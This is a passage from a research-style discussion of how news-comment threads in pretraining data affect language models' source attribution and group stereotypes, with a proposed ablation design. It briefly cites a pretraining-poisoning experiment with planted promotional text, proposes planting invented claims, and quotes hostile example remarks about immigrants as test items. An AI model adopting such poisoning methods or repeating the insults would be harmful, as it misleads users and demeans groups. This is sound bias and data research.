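| Anonymous reader | No | 51% | 55% | 9% |
| Anonymous reader | Yes | 52% | 71% | 31% |

Each failure has its own score:

- Misjudgment = rating − actual accuracy
- Unused judgment = belief − rating
- Misattribution = share of readers' claims credited to the newspaper

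For anonymous readers on pages with the newspaper's name, misjudgment is 52 − 50 = 2 points, so the model's judgment of the readers' record is close to accurate. Unused judgment is 71 − 52 = 19 points. Misattribution is 31%, with a 95% interval of about 25% to 37% based on 200 claims.

Most of the difference comes from the newspaper's name. Without it, unused judgment is only 4 points and misattribution is 9%. Because the name is invented, it gives no information about whether a reader is right, so the model is treating the comments as if they had the newspaper's authority.

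The last two scores overlap, because a model that mistakes a reader's claim for a reporter's has a reason to believe it. Suppose the model's average belief is 89% for the 62 claims it credited to the newspaper and 63% for the other 138. The 89% is close to its belief in reporters' claims, which suggests that it treated these comments as reporting. For the other 138 claims, belief exceeds the rating by 63 − 52 = 11 points, so misattribution may account for about 8 points of the overall 19-point gap. Some of the 62 claims may also have been more plausible, which the researchers can check by measuring the model's belief in the same claims without the newspaper's name.

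Another model could reach the same 71% belief differently. If it estimated that anonymous readers are right 70% of the time and attributed only 2% of their claims to the newspaper, its misjudgment would be 20 points and its unused judgment 1 point. Clearer speaker labels might help the first model but would do little for the second, which already identifies speakers well but overestimates how often anonymous readers are right.

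## Testing for learned associations about groups

A comment can affect a model even if the model correctly distinguishes it from reporting. Suppose the city-budget report includes the neutral sentence "Immigrants made up 8% of new applicants for housing support", and a reader writes underneath, "Freeloaders, the lot of them." The comment doesn't name immigrants, but the article in the same document does, so training on the page makes "freeloaders" slightly more probable after a text that mentions immigrants. One page has almost no effect, but thousands could produce a learned association, especially if such remarks are rarer under articles about other groups.

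Co-occurrence, imitation and persistent association are distinct. Co-occurrence means that two words appear together in the text more often than chance would predict. Imitation means that the model writes hostile remarks about immigrants when it continues a comment thread, because such threads often contain them. A persistent association also appears when the model isn't writing a comment, such as in a draft news report or an answer about housing policy. It is the closest thing to a belief that a test can measure. Co-occurrence in the training text might lead to imitation alone or to a persistent association as well, so counting words in a corpus can't replace testing the model.

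### A small co-occurrence count

The usual measure of co-occurrence is pointwise mutual information, or PMI. For words u and v,

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) P(v))],

where P(u) is the share of documents that contain u, and P(u, v) is the share that contain both words. PMI is 0 if the words appear together exactly as often as they would by chance. Each additional point means that they appear together twice as often.

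Take an invented corpus of 1,000 local news pages, each with a comment thread. The table counts documents under three treatments of the threads.

| Treatment | Documents | With "immigrants" | With "freeloaders" | With both | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threads deleted | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Threads joined to articles | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 32 | 2 |
| Threads as separate documents | 2,000 | 125 | 80 | 10 | 1 |

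When the threads are joined to the articles, 10% of the 1,000 documents contain "immigrants" and 8% contain "freeloaders". If the two words occurred independently, 0.8% of documents, or 8, would contain both. The actual number is 32, four times as many, so PMI is log₂ 4 = 2.

Splitting the pages halves the PMI because the group's name doesn't appear in most of the hostile threads. Of the 31 threads that contain "freeloaders" under an article about immigrants, only 9 also contain the word "immigrants". In the other 22, a reader needs the article to tell which group is meant.

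Suppose "farmers" also appears in 100 of the articles and 25 of the threads, and that it appears with "freeloaders" in 1, 8 and 5 documents under the three treatments. Its PMI with "freeloaders" is then 0 under all three. The threads added many insults to the corpus, but they created an association only for the group that appeared with insults more often than its frequency would predict.

PMI doesn't account for meaning, so a comment that says "immigrants are not freeloaders" counts the same as an insult. It is also unreliable for rare words. If two of the ten articles with "freeloaders" mentioned immigrants, instead of one, the PMI in the first row would rise from 0 to 1.

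Co-occurrence counts also depend on how close together two words must be. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, set the limit at 40 words. This method would miss the connection on a page where the article names immigrants 1,000 words above an insult in the comments, but a model that reads the whole page could still learn it.

Yahia and colleagues examined whether associations in the training text predict a model's preferences. They took pairs of sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". For each pair, they used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to calculate how much more strongly the corpus associated the group with the stereotyped word than with its opposite. Models tended to favour the stereotyped sentence more when the corpus association was stronger, even after the researchers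 controlled for word frequency and sentence length. The correlation was absent at the start of training and appeared within the first 2,000 steps. The result is only a correlation, and it covers all the training text, not just comments.

### Early evidence from web text

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), an audit of C4, was one of the first attempts to trace a group bias to a web corpus. It tested UnifiedQA, a question-answering model whose pretraining used C4, on 294,000 questions that compared 15 ethnicities. One question described an Arab woman and a Jewish woman taking classes together, then asked which was a bad driver. The model tended to favour "Jewish" and disfavour "Arab".

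The researchers then counted positive and negative words in paragraphs of C4 that mentioned either group. Of these words, 73.2% were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7% near "Arab", a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The gap was 4.5 points in New York Times text and absent in Al Jazeera text, so associations can differ by publisher. Dodge and colleagues stress that they didn't show the gap in C4 caused the model's bias. Their audit also didn't separate articles from comments.

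Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, had already gone further by changing the training text, although they measured toxicity in general, not associations with particular groups. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, split each in half, and had models continue the first half 25 times. Given a non-toxic opening, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation 48% of the time. With 25 attempts per opening, a toxicity rate as low as 2.6% per continuation would be enough to produce that figure.

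The researchers then continued GPT-2's pretraining on about 150,000 documents. The rate fell from 48% to 23% when the documents were non-toxic and rose to 77% when they were toxic. The text a model learns from can therefore change how it continues a neutral sentence. But Gehman and colleagues scored toxicity with Perspective API, and they warn that such classifiers overrate the toxicity of harmless text that mentions minorities, such as "I'm a gay man". A comparison between groups could end up measuring the classifier's bias instead of the model's.

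Later work addressed some of these gaps. In the 4chan experiment described earlier, Li and colleagues trained models from scratch and tested them with two sets of prompts. One set, ToxiGen, includes toxic text aimed at 13 demographic groups, but the published scores average over the groups, so they don't show whether the 4chan text made the model more hostile to some groups than to others.

### Partisan news and social media

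Text can change how a model treats groups even when it isn't openly hateful. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) built six corpora of similar size, with left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from both news outlets and Reddit. They used a classifier to remove potentially hateful text, then continued pretraining RoBERTa and GPT-2 on each corpus.

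Feng and colleagues measured the models' politics by recording whether each model agreed with 62 political statements and converting the answers into social and economic scores from −10 to 10. RoBERTa's social score moved by an average of 1.60 points after training on Reddit and 0.64 after training on news. Its economic score moved more after training on news (0.90) than on Reddit (0.61). The largest shift they highlight came from training on left-leaning Reddit text, which moved the social score from 2.97 to −3.03.

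They then trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, using the same examples. The table shows the scores for detecting hate speech against two groups, where higher is better.

| Further pretraining | Against Black people | Against white people |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.93 | 86.22 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.81 | 86.35 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.84 | 85.13 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.03 | 86.86 |

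The political leaning of the text mattered more on Reddit than in news, particularly for hate speech against white people. But the differences are at most two points, and Reddit differs from news in subject as well as style. The experiment is relevant here because it compares text by journalists with text by ordinary users, but it didn't use comments under articles. RoBERTa had also already been pretrained, so the results may not apply to a model trained on both kinds of text from the start.

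### Experiments that change the pretraining text

Two studies from 2026 compare models trained from scratch on different text. Both use StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, collections of sentence pairs, with one sentence expressing a stereotype and the other reversing it. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher length-adjusted probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

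In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained small models on 100 million words of mostly simple English, such as children's books and subtitles. Classifiers marked 3.39% of the sentences as toxic or hateful. Removing these sentences clearly lowered the average of the two bias scores. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt the model's language ability about as much but didn't lower bias to the same extent. The reduction therefore came from removing toxicity rather than from shrinking the corpus.

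Rewriting the toxic sentences with a large language model lowered bias surprisingly little. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rewriting may have introduced the larger model's biases. A polite paraphrase may also preserve the association. "Freeloaders, the lot of them" might become "These people rely too heavily on public support", which still connects the group with dependence.

Another of their experiments tested co-occurrence more directly. They added a gender-reversed copy of every sentence that had a gendered word, so that men and women appeared equally often in each context. This clearly reduced bias, while duplicating random sentences reduced it only a little. The result held across four random seeds, which set a model's starting values. Together, these experiments are the best evidence here that hostile or unbalanced text causes group bias. But the models were tiny, and they filled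 in missing words using the text on both sides rather than predicting the next word.

Yahia and colleagues compared 25 existing models that are larger and do predict the next token. Each has one billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens from a different data mixture. One comparison tested the effect of removing Reddit from Dolma 1.7, an open corpus, and others tested the effect of the quality filters discussed earlier.

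| Training text | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 1.7 | 56.2% | 61.0% |
| Dolma 1.7 without Reddit | 56.3% | 60.4% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 10% by FineWeb-Edu filter | 55.4% | 60.3% |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 3% by FineWeb-Edu filter | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| Falcon+CC | 56.1% | 61.7% |
| Falcon+CC, top 10% by DCLM filter | 59.8% | 63.7% |

Removing Reddit made almost no difference to the overall scores. It brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Ten smaller models that differed only in their random seed varied by 3.9 points on CrowS-Pairs, so chance could easily hide a real effect of Reddit. The same ten models varied by 19.4 points on the sentence pairs about physical appearance, of which there are only 72.

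The filters had larger effects. It is too early to attribute the lower and higher bias scores in the table to comments, even though Wettig and colleagues found that the FineWeb-Edu filter roughly halves the share of comment sections and the DCLM filter raises it. The filters change the whole mixture of subjects and styles, and applying the DCLM filter to DCLM-Baseline lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by 1.9 points. An overall score near 50% can also result from opposite preferences that cancel out. Across the 25 models, the average was 75% for stereotypes about disability and 43% for those about sexual orientation.

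The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Trhlik and colleagues removed hostile sentences, whereas the Reddit comparison removed a whole source, most of which may have been harmless. If hostile sentences cause most of the bias, a developer could gain more by removing the worst comments than by removing every thread, provided it can identify them.

### What filters remove along with hostility

Software that removes hostile text often removes text by and about the people it is meant to protect. C4's developers discarded every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. Dodge and colleagues used a model to estimate each page's dialect and found that the rule removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. The rule was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. In a hand-checked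 sample of removed pages, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

A more recent audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), found similar problems in other filters. It ran four pretraining filters on sentences from Common Crawl and compared the groups mentioned in sentences that at least one filter flagged. A list of sexual words accounted for 76.8% of the flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people, and for 61.4% of those that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. A list of slurs, by contrast, flagged mentions of transgender people less often than mentions of cisgender people. Because the comparison includes only flagged sentences, it doesn't show what share of all text about each group either list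 would remove.

Two annotators read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this isn't the error rate for ordinary web text. All four filters also missed 2,948 sentences that MD-Judge, a model that checks text for safety, classed as toxic or as harmful portrayals of people.

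On the city-budget page, a word list might remove an immigrant's own account, "As an immigrant, I've been called a freeloader at council meetings", and keep the accusation "We all know who's living off our taxes". Deleting entire threads avoids this selective loss but removes both comments. Masking only the hostile sentences preserves the discussion around them, but it still relies on a classifier to choose the sentences. If the classifier's errors fell mostly on one group, the model would get less practice writing about that group.

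### A matched-group test

A test for learned associations should change only the name of the group. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) is a useful example. Its dataset puts 165 identities into four sentence structures, such as "Consider yourself [identity]. We are", and includes versions with no identity. The score is based on the probabilities a model assigns to positive and negative next words. The test below adapts this method to mixed pages, and no one is known to have run it.

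1. Write 200 short, neutral passages about local news, each with a space for the name of a group.
2. Fill the space with "immigrants", "farmers", "pensioners" and "students", and with "residents" as a baseline.
3. Write each passage in article style and in comment style, with the same facts and no hostile words in either.
4. End with an unfinished sentence, and compare the probabilities of a hostile and a favourable ending.
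5. Test the base model, then repeat the test after later training.

| Style | Prompt | Hostile ending | Favourable ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | Immigrants made up 8% of new applicants for housing support, the council said. As a group, they are | lazy | hard-working |
| Comment | so immigrants are 8% of new applicants for housing support now. as a group theyre | lazy | hard-working |

The score for immigrants compared with farmers is the ratio

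R = [P(hostile | immigrants) / P(favourable | immigrants)] ÷ [P(hostile | farmers) / P(favourable | farmers)],

with a geometric mean over the 200 passages. If R is 3, the hostile ending gains three times as much on the favourable one when the passage is about immigrants. The general frequency of "lazy" cancels out because both groups have the same endings. CrowS-Pairs lacks this protection when it replaces "old people" with "young people" and scores the whole sentence, because the model may simply find one name more common.

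Short prompts don't reproduce the link between an article and its comment thread, so a further version of the test should show the model a complete neutral article that names the group, followed by a comment heading, and score the first comment. For comparison, the model should also continue the same article with another paragraph of reporting. If R is high only after the comment heading, the model has learned what readers tend to write under such articles but doesn't apply it to the reporting.

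### Reading the results before and after later training

The following values of R are invented. They compare immigrants with farmers for two models.

| Model | Stage | Article style | Comment style |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Base | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| A | After later training | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| B | Base | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| B | After later training | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Model A imitates hostile comments, but only Model B carries the association into article style. Later training makes the two models equally mild in comment style, so a test using only comments would miss this difference. If the logarithm of R has a standard deviation of 1.5 across passages, the 95% interval extends by a factor of about 1.23 in each direction. The values of 1.1 and 1.2 are then indistinguishable from 1, while 1.8 and above are clearly different.

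Published results suggest that Model B's pattern is plausible. Yahia and colleagues followed one model, OLMo 2 1B, closely and found that its stereotyped preferences formed mostly within the first 7% of pretraining and changed little afterwards. For three model families, they also copied internal activity between the base model and its later version. They first disrupted the group's name in a sentence, which weakened the stereotyped preference, then restored the activity at one position. Activity from the base model restored the later model's preference about as well as the later model's own activity did, which suggests that the later training left the association largely in place.

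Li and colleagues found that later training could greatly reduce toxic output, even on prompts about demographic groups. Their results may differ from those of Yahia and colleagues because Li and colleagues scored text that the models wrote, while Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities of sentences that the models were given. A model can stop writing insults and still assign a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence.

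The test should therefore include written answers as well as probabilities. After the model's later training, the researchers can ask it ordinary questions, such as whether the council should extend housing support to a particular group, and have people rate the answers for hostility. Replacing the group's name with "[group]" before the rating keeps the raters' views of the group from affecting the scores, and using human raters avoids the bias of toxicity classifiers. Multiple-choice questions are less suitable for a base model. Yahia and colleagues found that some models had a strong tendency to choose particular answer letters, which could produce a bias score near zero whatever associations the models had learned.

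A value of R near 1 isn't always a good result, because a model that has learned almost nothing about immigrants would also score 1. To detect this, the researchers should measure how well the model predicts text that members of each group have written about themselves, including text in dialects that filters tend to remove. Filtering the comments causes a different harm if it makes these predictions worse, even if it brings R closer to 1.

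## Running a controlled comparison of training with and without comments

The tests described so far can show that a model attributes readers' claims to newspapers or links a group with an insult, but they can't establish that newspaper comments caused the problem. Establishing the cause requires a data ablation. *Dolma* (2024), the paper on an open training corpus, describes how researchers change one decision about the data, keep the model's architecture and training the same, and compare the result with a baseline.

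No one appears to have published a controlled comparison of training with and without the comments under news articles. Three searches of a preprint server and one of the web had found none by early December 2026.

The closest work to this comparison is the planted-comment experiment in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. It mixed short promotional questions and answers into the training data, but the paper doesn't report attaching them to articles. Li and colleagues compared models trained on the output of different extractors, but extractors differ in much more than whether they keep comments. Using jusText, for example, lowered scores on a programming test by up to 3.6 percentage points.

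### Five versions of the same pages

The design below would fill the gap. It uses four main versions of the same news pages, plus a control that swaps the comment threads between articles. In every version, a page consists of an article followed by a second part of equal length.

| Version | Second part | Can the model use the article to predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Joined | The article's own thread | Yes |
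| Article only | Replacement text from elsewhere | No |
| Separate | The article's own thread | No |
| Labelled | The article's own thread, with a source label before each comment | Yes |
| Shuffled (control) | The thread from another article | Yes |

The separate and article-only versions differ only in whether the second part consists of comments, so comparing them measures the effect of the comments themselves. The joined and separate versions contain the same words, so any difference between the models trained on them comes from presenting the comments as a continuation of the article.

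The shuffled version tests whether it matters which article a comment thread follows. Researchers should swap threads within one newspaper, but between articles on different subjects. The remark "Freeloaders, the lot of them" might then move from a report on housing support to one about a football club. Both models are trained on the same articles and comments, so if the joined model links immigrants with freeloading and the shuffled model doesn't, the link depends on the article above the remark.

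Labels name the author and also mark where a new segment starts. Freeburg's results suggest that a boundary marker can help a model predict text, whatever notation the marker uses. If the labelled model does better than the joined one, the researchers could train another version with a marker that doesn't name the author, such as "new segment", to test whether the author's identity made the difference.

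### Fitting a page into the model's window

The published setup that needs the least compute to copy is that of Wettig and colleagues, who trained models of 1.44 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens, with a context window of 2,048 tokens. At 1.3 tokens per word, the city-budget page has about 3,380 tokens, so most of its thread would fall outside the window that contains the article. The joined version would then unintentionally separate most of the thread from the article.

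Keeping only the first 15 comments makes room for labels in a 2,048-token sequence. The article takes 780 tokens and the comments 975, which leaves 293 for 16 labels. The unlabelled versions can leave that space empty, so every run takes the same number of steps.

Each page should start at the beginning of a context window. In the separate and article-only versions, the training program blocks attention between the article and the thread but keeps both in the same positions. A thread in a real corpus might repeat the headline, but the threads here shouldn't, because that would partly rejoin them to the article.

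Two million such pages would take up 4.1 billion of the 28.8 billion tokens. The remaining 24.7 billion should be identical in every version. They can include forums, as a real corpus would, but no other newspaper comment threads, because then even the article-only model would learn from news comments.

### Why the article-only version needs replacement text

Deleting the threads removes 1.95 billion tokens, and every simple way of dealing with the gap changes something else:

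- Leaving it empty gives the model less text to learn from.
- Filling it with the same articles means that the model reads each one 2.25 times on average instead of once.
- Filling it with random web pages changes the mix of topics, because random pages contain less about politics and crime than newspaper threads do.

Only replacing the comments with new text on the same subjects keeps the total number of tokens, the number of times each article is repeated and the topic mix constant. Researchers can label the threads by topic with a classifier such as WebOrganizer's, then draw the same number of tokens on each topic from other pages. They should match the topics of the threads, not those of the articles, since many comments have little to do with the article above them.

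The article-only version still can't isolate the effect of removing comments, because the replacement text also changes what the model trains on. Edited news adds more journalism, while forum posts add other people's arguments. Myntti and colleagues faced the same difficulty with their mixtures of registers. The best response is to train a second article-only version with a different kind of replacement text. If edited news and forum posts lead to similar results, the choice of replacement text probably doesn't matter much.

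### Planting claims that the tests can use

To test attribution, researchers have to know who made each claim, so they must plant invented claims in the articles and comments before training. The article-only version leaves out the claims planted in comments, but researchers can still ask the model trained on it about them. Its answers measure how often a model names the newspaper as the source of a claim that was not in its training data.

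If each of the 2 million pages carries one of 1,770 readers' claims, each claim appears on about 1,130 pages. This may be too few, because the fine-tuned models in Slocum and colleagues' study usually needed at least 2,000 documents per claim. The researchers can find the right number in a pilot. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) used a program that measured the probability the model assigned to a set of invented facts every 1,000 training steps, then raised or lowered how often those facts appeared. By the end, the model answered 25% of questions about them correctly. The researchers should use such a program only in the pilot and then keep the schedule fixed, because adjusting it separately in each run would give the versions different data.

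### What the training runs would cost

One run in Wettig and colleagues' setup took the equivalent of 183 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The table assumes three random seeds per version, and each seed also determines the order of the training data.

| Runs | Number | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Four main versions, three seeds each | 12 | 2,196 |
| Shuffled control, three seeds | 3 | 549 |
| All five versions | 15 | 2,745 |

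A machine with eight chips would finish the 12 main runs in about eleven and a half days and the control in another three. These figures leave out pilots, data preparation and testing. They seem realistic, because the largest model in the planted-comment experiment trained at a similar speed. That model was nearly the same size and trained on almost twice as much text in about nine hours on four H100 machines, or 288 chip-hours if each machine had eight chips.

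Wettig and colleagues trained 512 small models, each with 50 million parameters, in about 360 hours altogether. At that rate, training all five versions with ten seeds each would take about 35 hours. Such models may be too small to learn who made a claim, but training them first would expose mistakes in the data before the larger runs begin.

### How many prompts the test needs

Suppose the separate model credits 10% of readers' claims to the newspaper and the joined model 13%. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% significance level, the number of prompts per version is approximately

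n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

For rates of 10% and 13%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.2031 / 0.0009, or about 1,770 prompts. Detecting a difference between 10% and 20% would take only about 200. The prompts have to be independent, so each must be about a different claim. Asking about the mayor's brother in ten ways doesn't count as ten prompts.

The design has four main comparisons: separate against article-only, joined against separate, joined against shuffled, and joined against labelled. If each is tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is higher than 5%. A simple correction is to test each at 1.25%, which raises the number of prompts needed to about 2,520.

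### Why more prompts can't replace more seeds

The formula treats each version as having one fixed error rate, but two models trained on the same data with different seeds will have somewhat different rates. Testing on more prompts measures each trained model's rate more precisely, but provides no information about models trained with other seeds.

If σ is the standard deviation between seeds, k is the number of seeds and n is the number of prompts per run, the variance of a version's average error rate is roughly

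[σ² + p(1 − p)/n] / k.

Increasing n shrinks only the second term inside the brackets, whereas increasing k shrinks both. The table assumes that σ is 2 percentage points.

| Seeds per version | Prompts per run | Standard error of the difference | H100 hours, four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,770 | 1.75 points | 2,196 |
| 3 | 17,700 | 1.64 points | 2,196 |
| 9 | 1,770 | 1.01 points | 6,588 |

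Using ten times as many prompts barely improves the estimate. With three seeds, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of more than 6 points. Nine seeds would give it about an 80% chance of detecting the 3-point difference. Three seeds would be enough to detect that difference only if σ were below about 0.6 points.

Nobody knows σ for an attribution test, and published figures for other tests are only a rough guide. Gao and colleagues repeated the last 10% of one training run on three different sets of data. The standard deviation was 0.1 points for the average over ten benchmarks but as high as 0.9 for single benchmarks. Independent runs would probably differ more, because these three shared the first 90% of training. Yu and colleagues trained small models with five seeds on each of two datasets, and every model trained on the better dataset beat every model trained on the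 other, but their scores were also averages over many tasks. A single narrow test is likely to vary more, as Yahia and colleagues' results on stereotypes about physical appearance did across ten seeds.

Using the same three seeds in every version would remove some of this noise, because the models being compared would start from the same values and read the shared text in the same order. It wouldn't remove all of it. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, got different results even when they repeated a stretch of training with the same starting model and the same data in the same order, which they attribute to how the work is divided among chips. A sensible plan is to start with three seeds, estimate σ, and add seeds according to a rule written down in advance.

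### Cheaper designs

Nadkarni and colleagues' method could answer part of the question with much less training. They took saved copies of the OLMo 2 models from early in pretraining, edited the next batch of training data, and trained only on that batch. In one experiment, they replaced documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". The models then learned fewer of the targeted facts, while their performance on other facts hardly changed. In another experiment, they swapped the gender of pronouns in documents about stereotyped professions, which reduced gender bias.

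The same approach would work for comments if the researchers could restore the threads from the archived HTML. They would train copies of one saved model on the same stretch of data, giving each copy a different one of the versions above. But the saved model may already have learned from thousands of threads, so a small effect over a short stretch wouldn't rule out a larger one over the whole of training.

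Bordt and Pawelczyk saved money another way, by running ten experiments in a single training run. Together the experiments changed 1.8% of the data and reproduced results from five earlier studies. To check whether the experiments affected one another, the researchers briefly continued training saved models on combinations of the experiments' data, and found almost no interaction.

One training run could contain joined pages about some invented towns, separate pages about others and labelled pages about the rest. This would work well for testing whether the model attributes particular claims to the right author, but not for measuring effects that spread across the whole model. If joined pages taught the model to treat newspapers as unreliable, it would do so in questions about every town, and comparing the towns would show no difference.

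The full experiment can use the same idea more safely. The tests of attribution, trust and group associations can all share the 15 runs, as long as the planted claims for one test don't mention the newspapers or groups used in another.

### Tracing answers back to the training text

When a model wrongly credits a claim to the newspaper, researchers will want to find where the claim came from in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches a model's entire training data for exact word sequences from its answer. Its index sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it, so a program can look up a phrase much like a word in a dictionary. The tool finds the longest matches, keeps those that are long or contain unusual words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. On 4.6 trillion tokens, this takes about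 4.5 seconds per answer.

Before training, the researchers could use a similar index of the experiment's much smaller corpus to check that no planted claim already appears in the shared text and that the article-only version contains no leftover comments. After training, they could search the index for the model's wrong answers. If the corpus labels each passage as article or comment, they could also see which one a matching phrase came from.

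A match doesn't prove that the passage influenced the answer, and OLMoTrace's developers warn against reading it that way. The model might have learned the same words elsewhere, or assembled them from more general patterns. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of finding the source of a model's factual answers. BM25 is an ordinary search method that matches words, while TrackStar estimates a passage's influence by comparing how training on the passage and training on the answer would each change the model.

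BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated the fact, but worse at finding passages that made the model more likely to give the answer. Some of the influential passages only reinforced a general expectation, such as which names are common. A model might therefore say that the mayor's brother holds the road contract partly because it has read many stories about officials who gave contracts to relatives. The gap between the two kinds of passage narrowed as models grew, so it may be smaller in the largest current models.

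The absence of an exact match in the training data does not prove that a model cannot reproduce a text. In one of Bordt and Pawelczyk's ten experiments, the model completed 74.4% of the test sequences word for word, although its training data did not contain them in that form.

Text matches are still good places to look for causes. When Nadkarni and colleagues used BM25 to find documents related to a set of science questions and replaced them, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 48.3%. That is still well above the 25% expected from guessing, so other documents also contributed. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the distinctive value of such tracing is in explaining results. In the comment experiment, tracing could help explain a difference that comparing the versions had already established.

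To check influence, Chang and colleagues gave the finished model one more training step on a single passage and measured how much the probability of the answer changed. As a follow-up, the researchers could do the same to the article-only model, using the joined, separate and labelled forms of one page, and compare how much each form raises the probability that the model credits the claim to the newspaper. One step at the end of training isn't the same as repeated exposure throughout, but the test takes seconds and can be run on thousands of pages.

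### Reading the results

The rates below are invented. They could stand for any of the harms, such as the share of readers' claims that the model attributes to the newspaper or the share of its answers that repeat a stereotype.

| Article only | Separate | Shuffled | Joined | Labelled | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | The comments cause the harm wherever they appear |
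| 5% | 5% | 15% | 15% | 5% | Comments do harm under any article, and labels prevent it |
| 5% | 5% | 15% | 15% | 15% | Comments do harm under any article, and labels don't help |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 15% | 5% | Comments do harm only under their own article |
| 15% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | Reading comments protects the model |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | Any effect is too small to detect |

Splitting the pages keeps the text and is enough if the comments do harm only when joined to an article. If they do harm wherever they appear, the developer should delete or filter the threads instead. The fifth row is more plausible than it may look, because the toxicity filters in Longpre and colleagues' experiments made models worse at recognising abuse.

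Some harms may depend on whether a comment appears with its own article. A model might learn to associate immigrants with an insult only when the comment follows the article it was written about, but it might attribute a rumour to the newspaper whichever of the newspaper's articles came before the comment.

The researchers should test each model before and after instruction training. In the planted-comment experiment, this training left about 40% of the effect in the smallest model but less than 15% in the two largest. A harm that remains after instruction training at 1.4 billion parameters might disappear in a larger model, so the comparison that matters most to a developer may need repeating at two model sizes.

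If all the rates are similar, the confidence intervals determine which differences can be ruled out. With three seeds and a σ of 2 points, the 95% interval for a difference extends nearly 5 points in each direction. A developer could rule out a rise from 5% to 15%, but not one from 5% to 8%.
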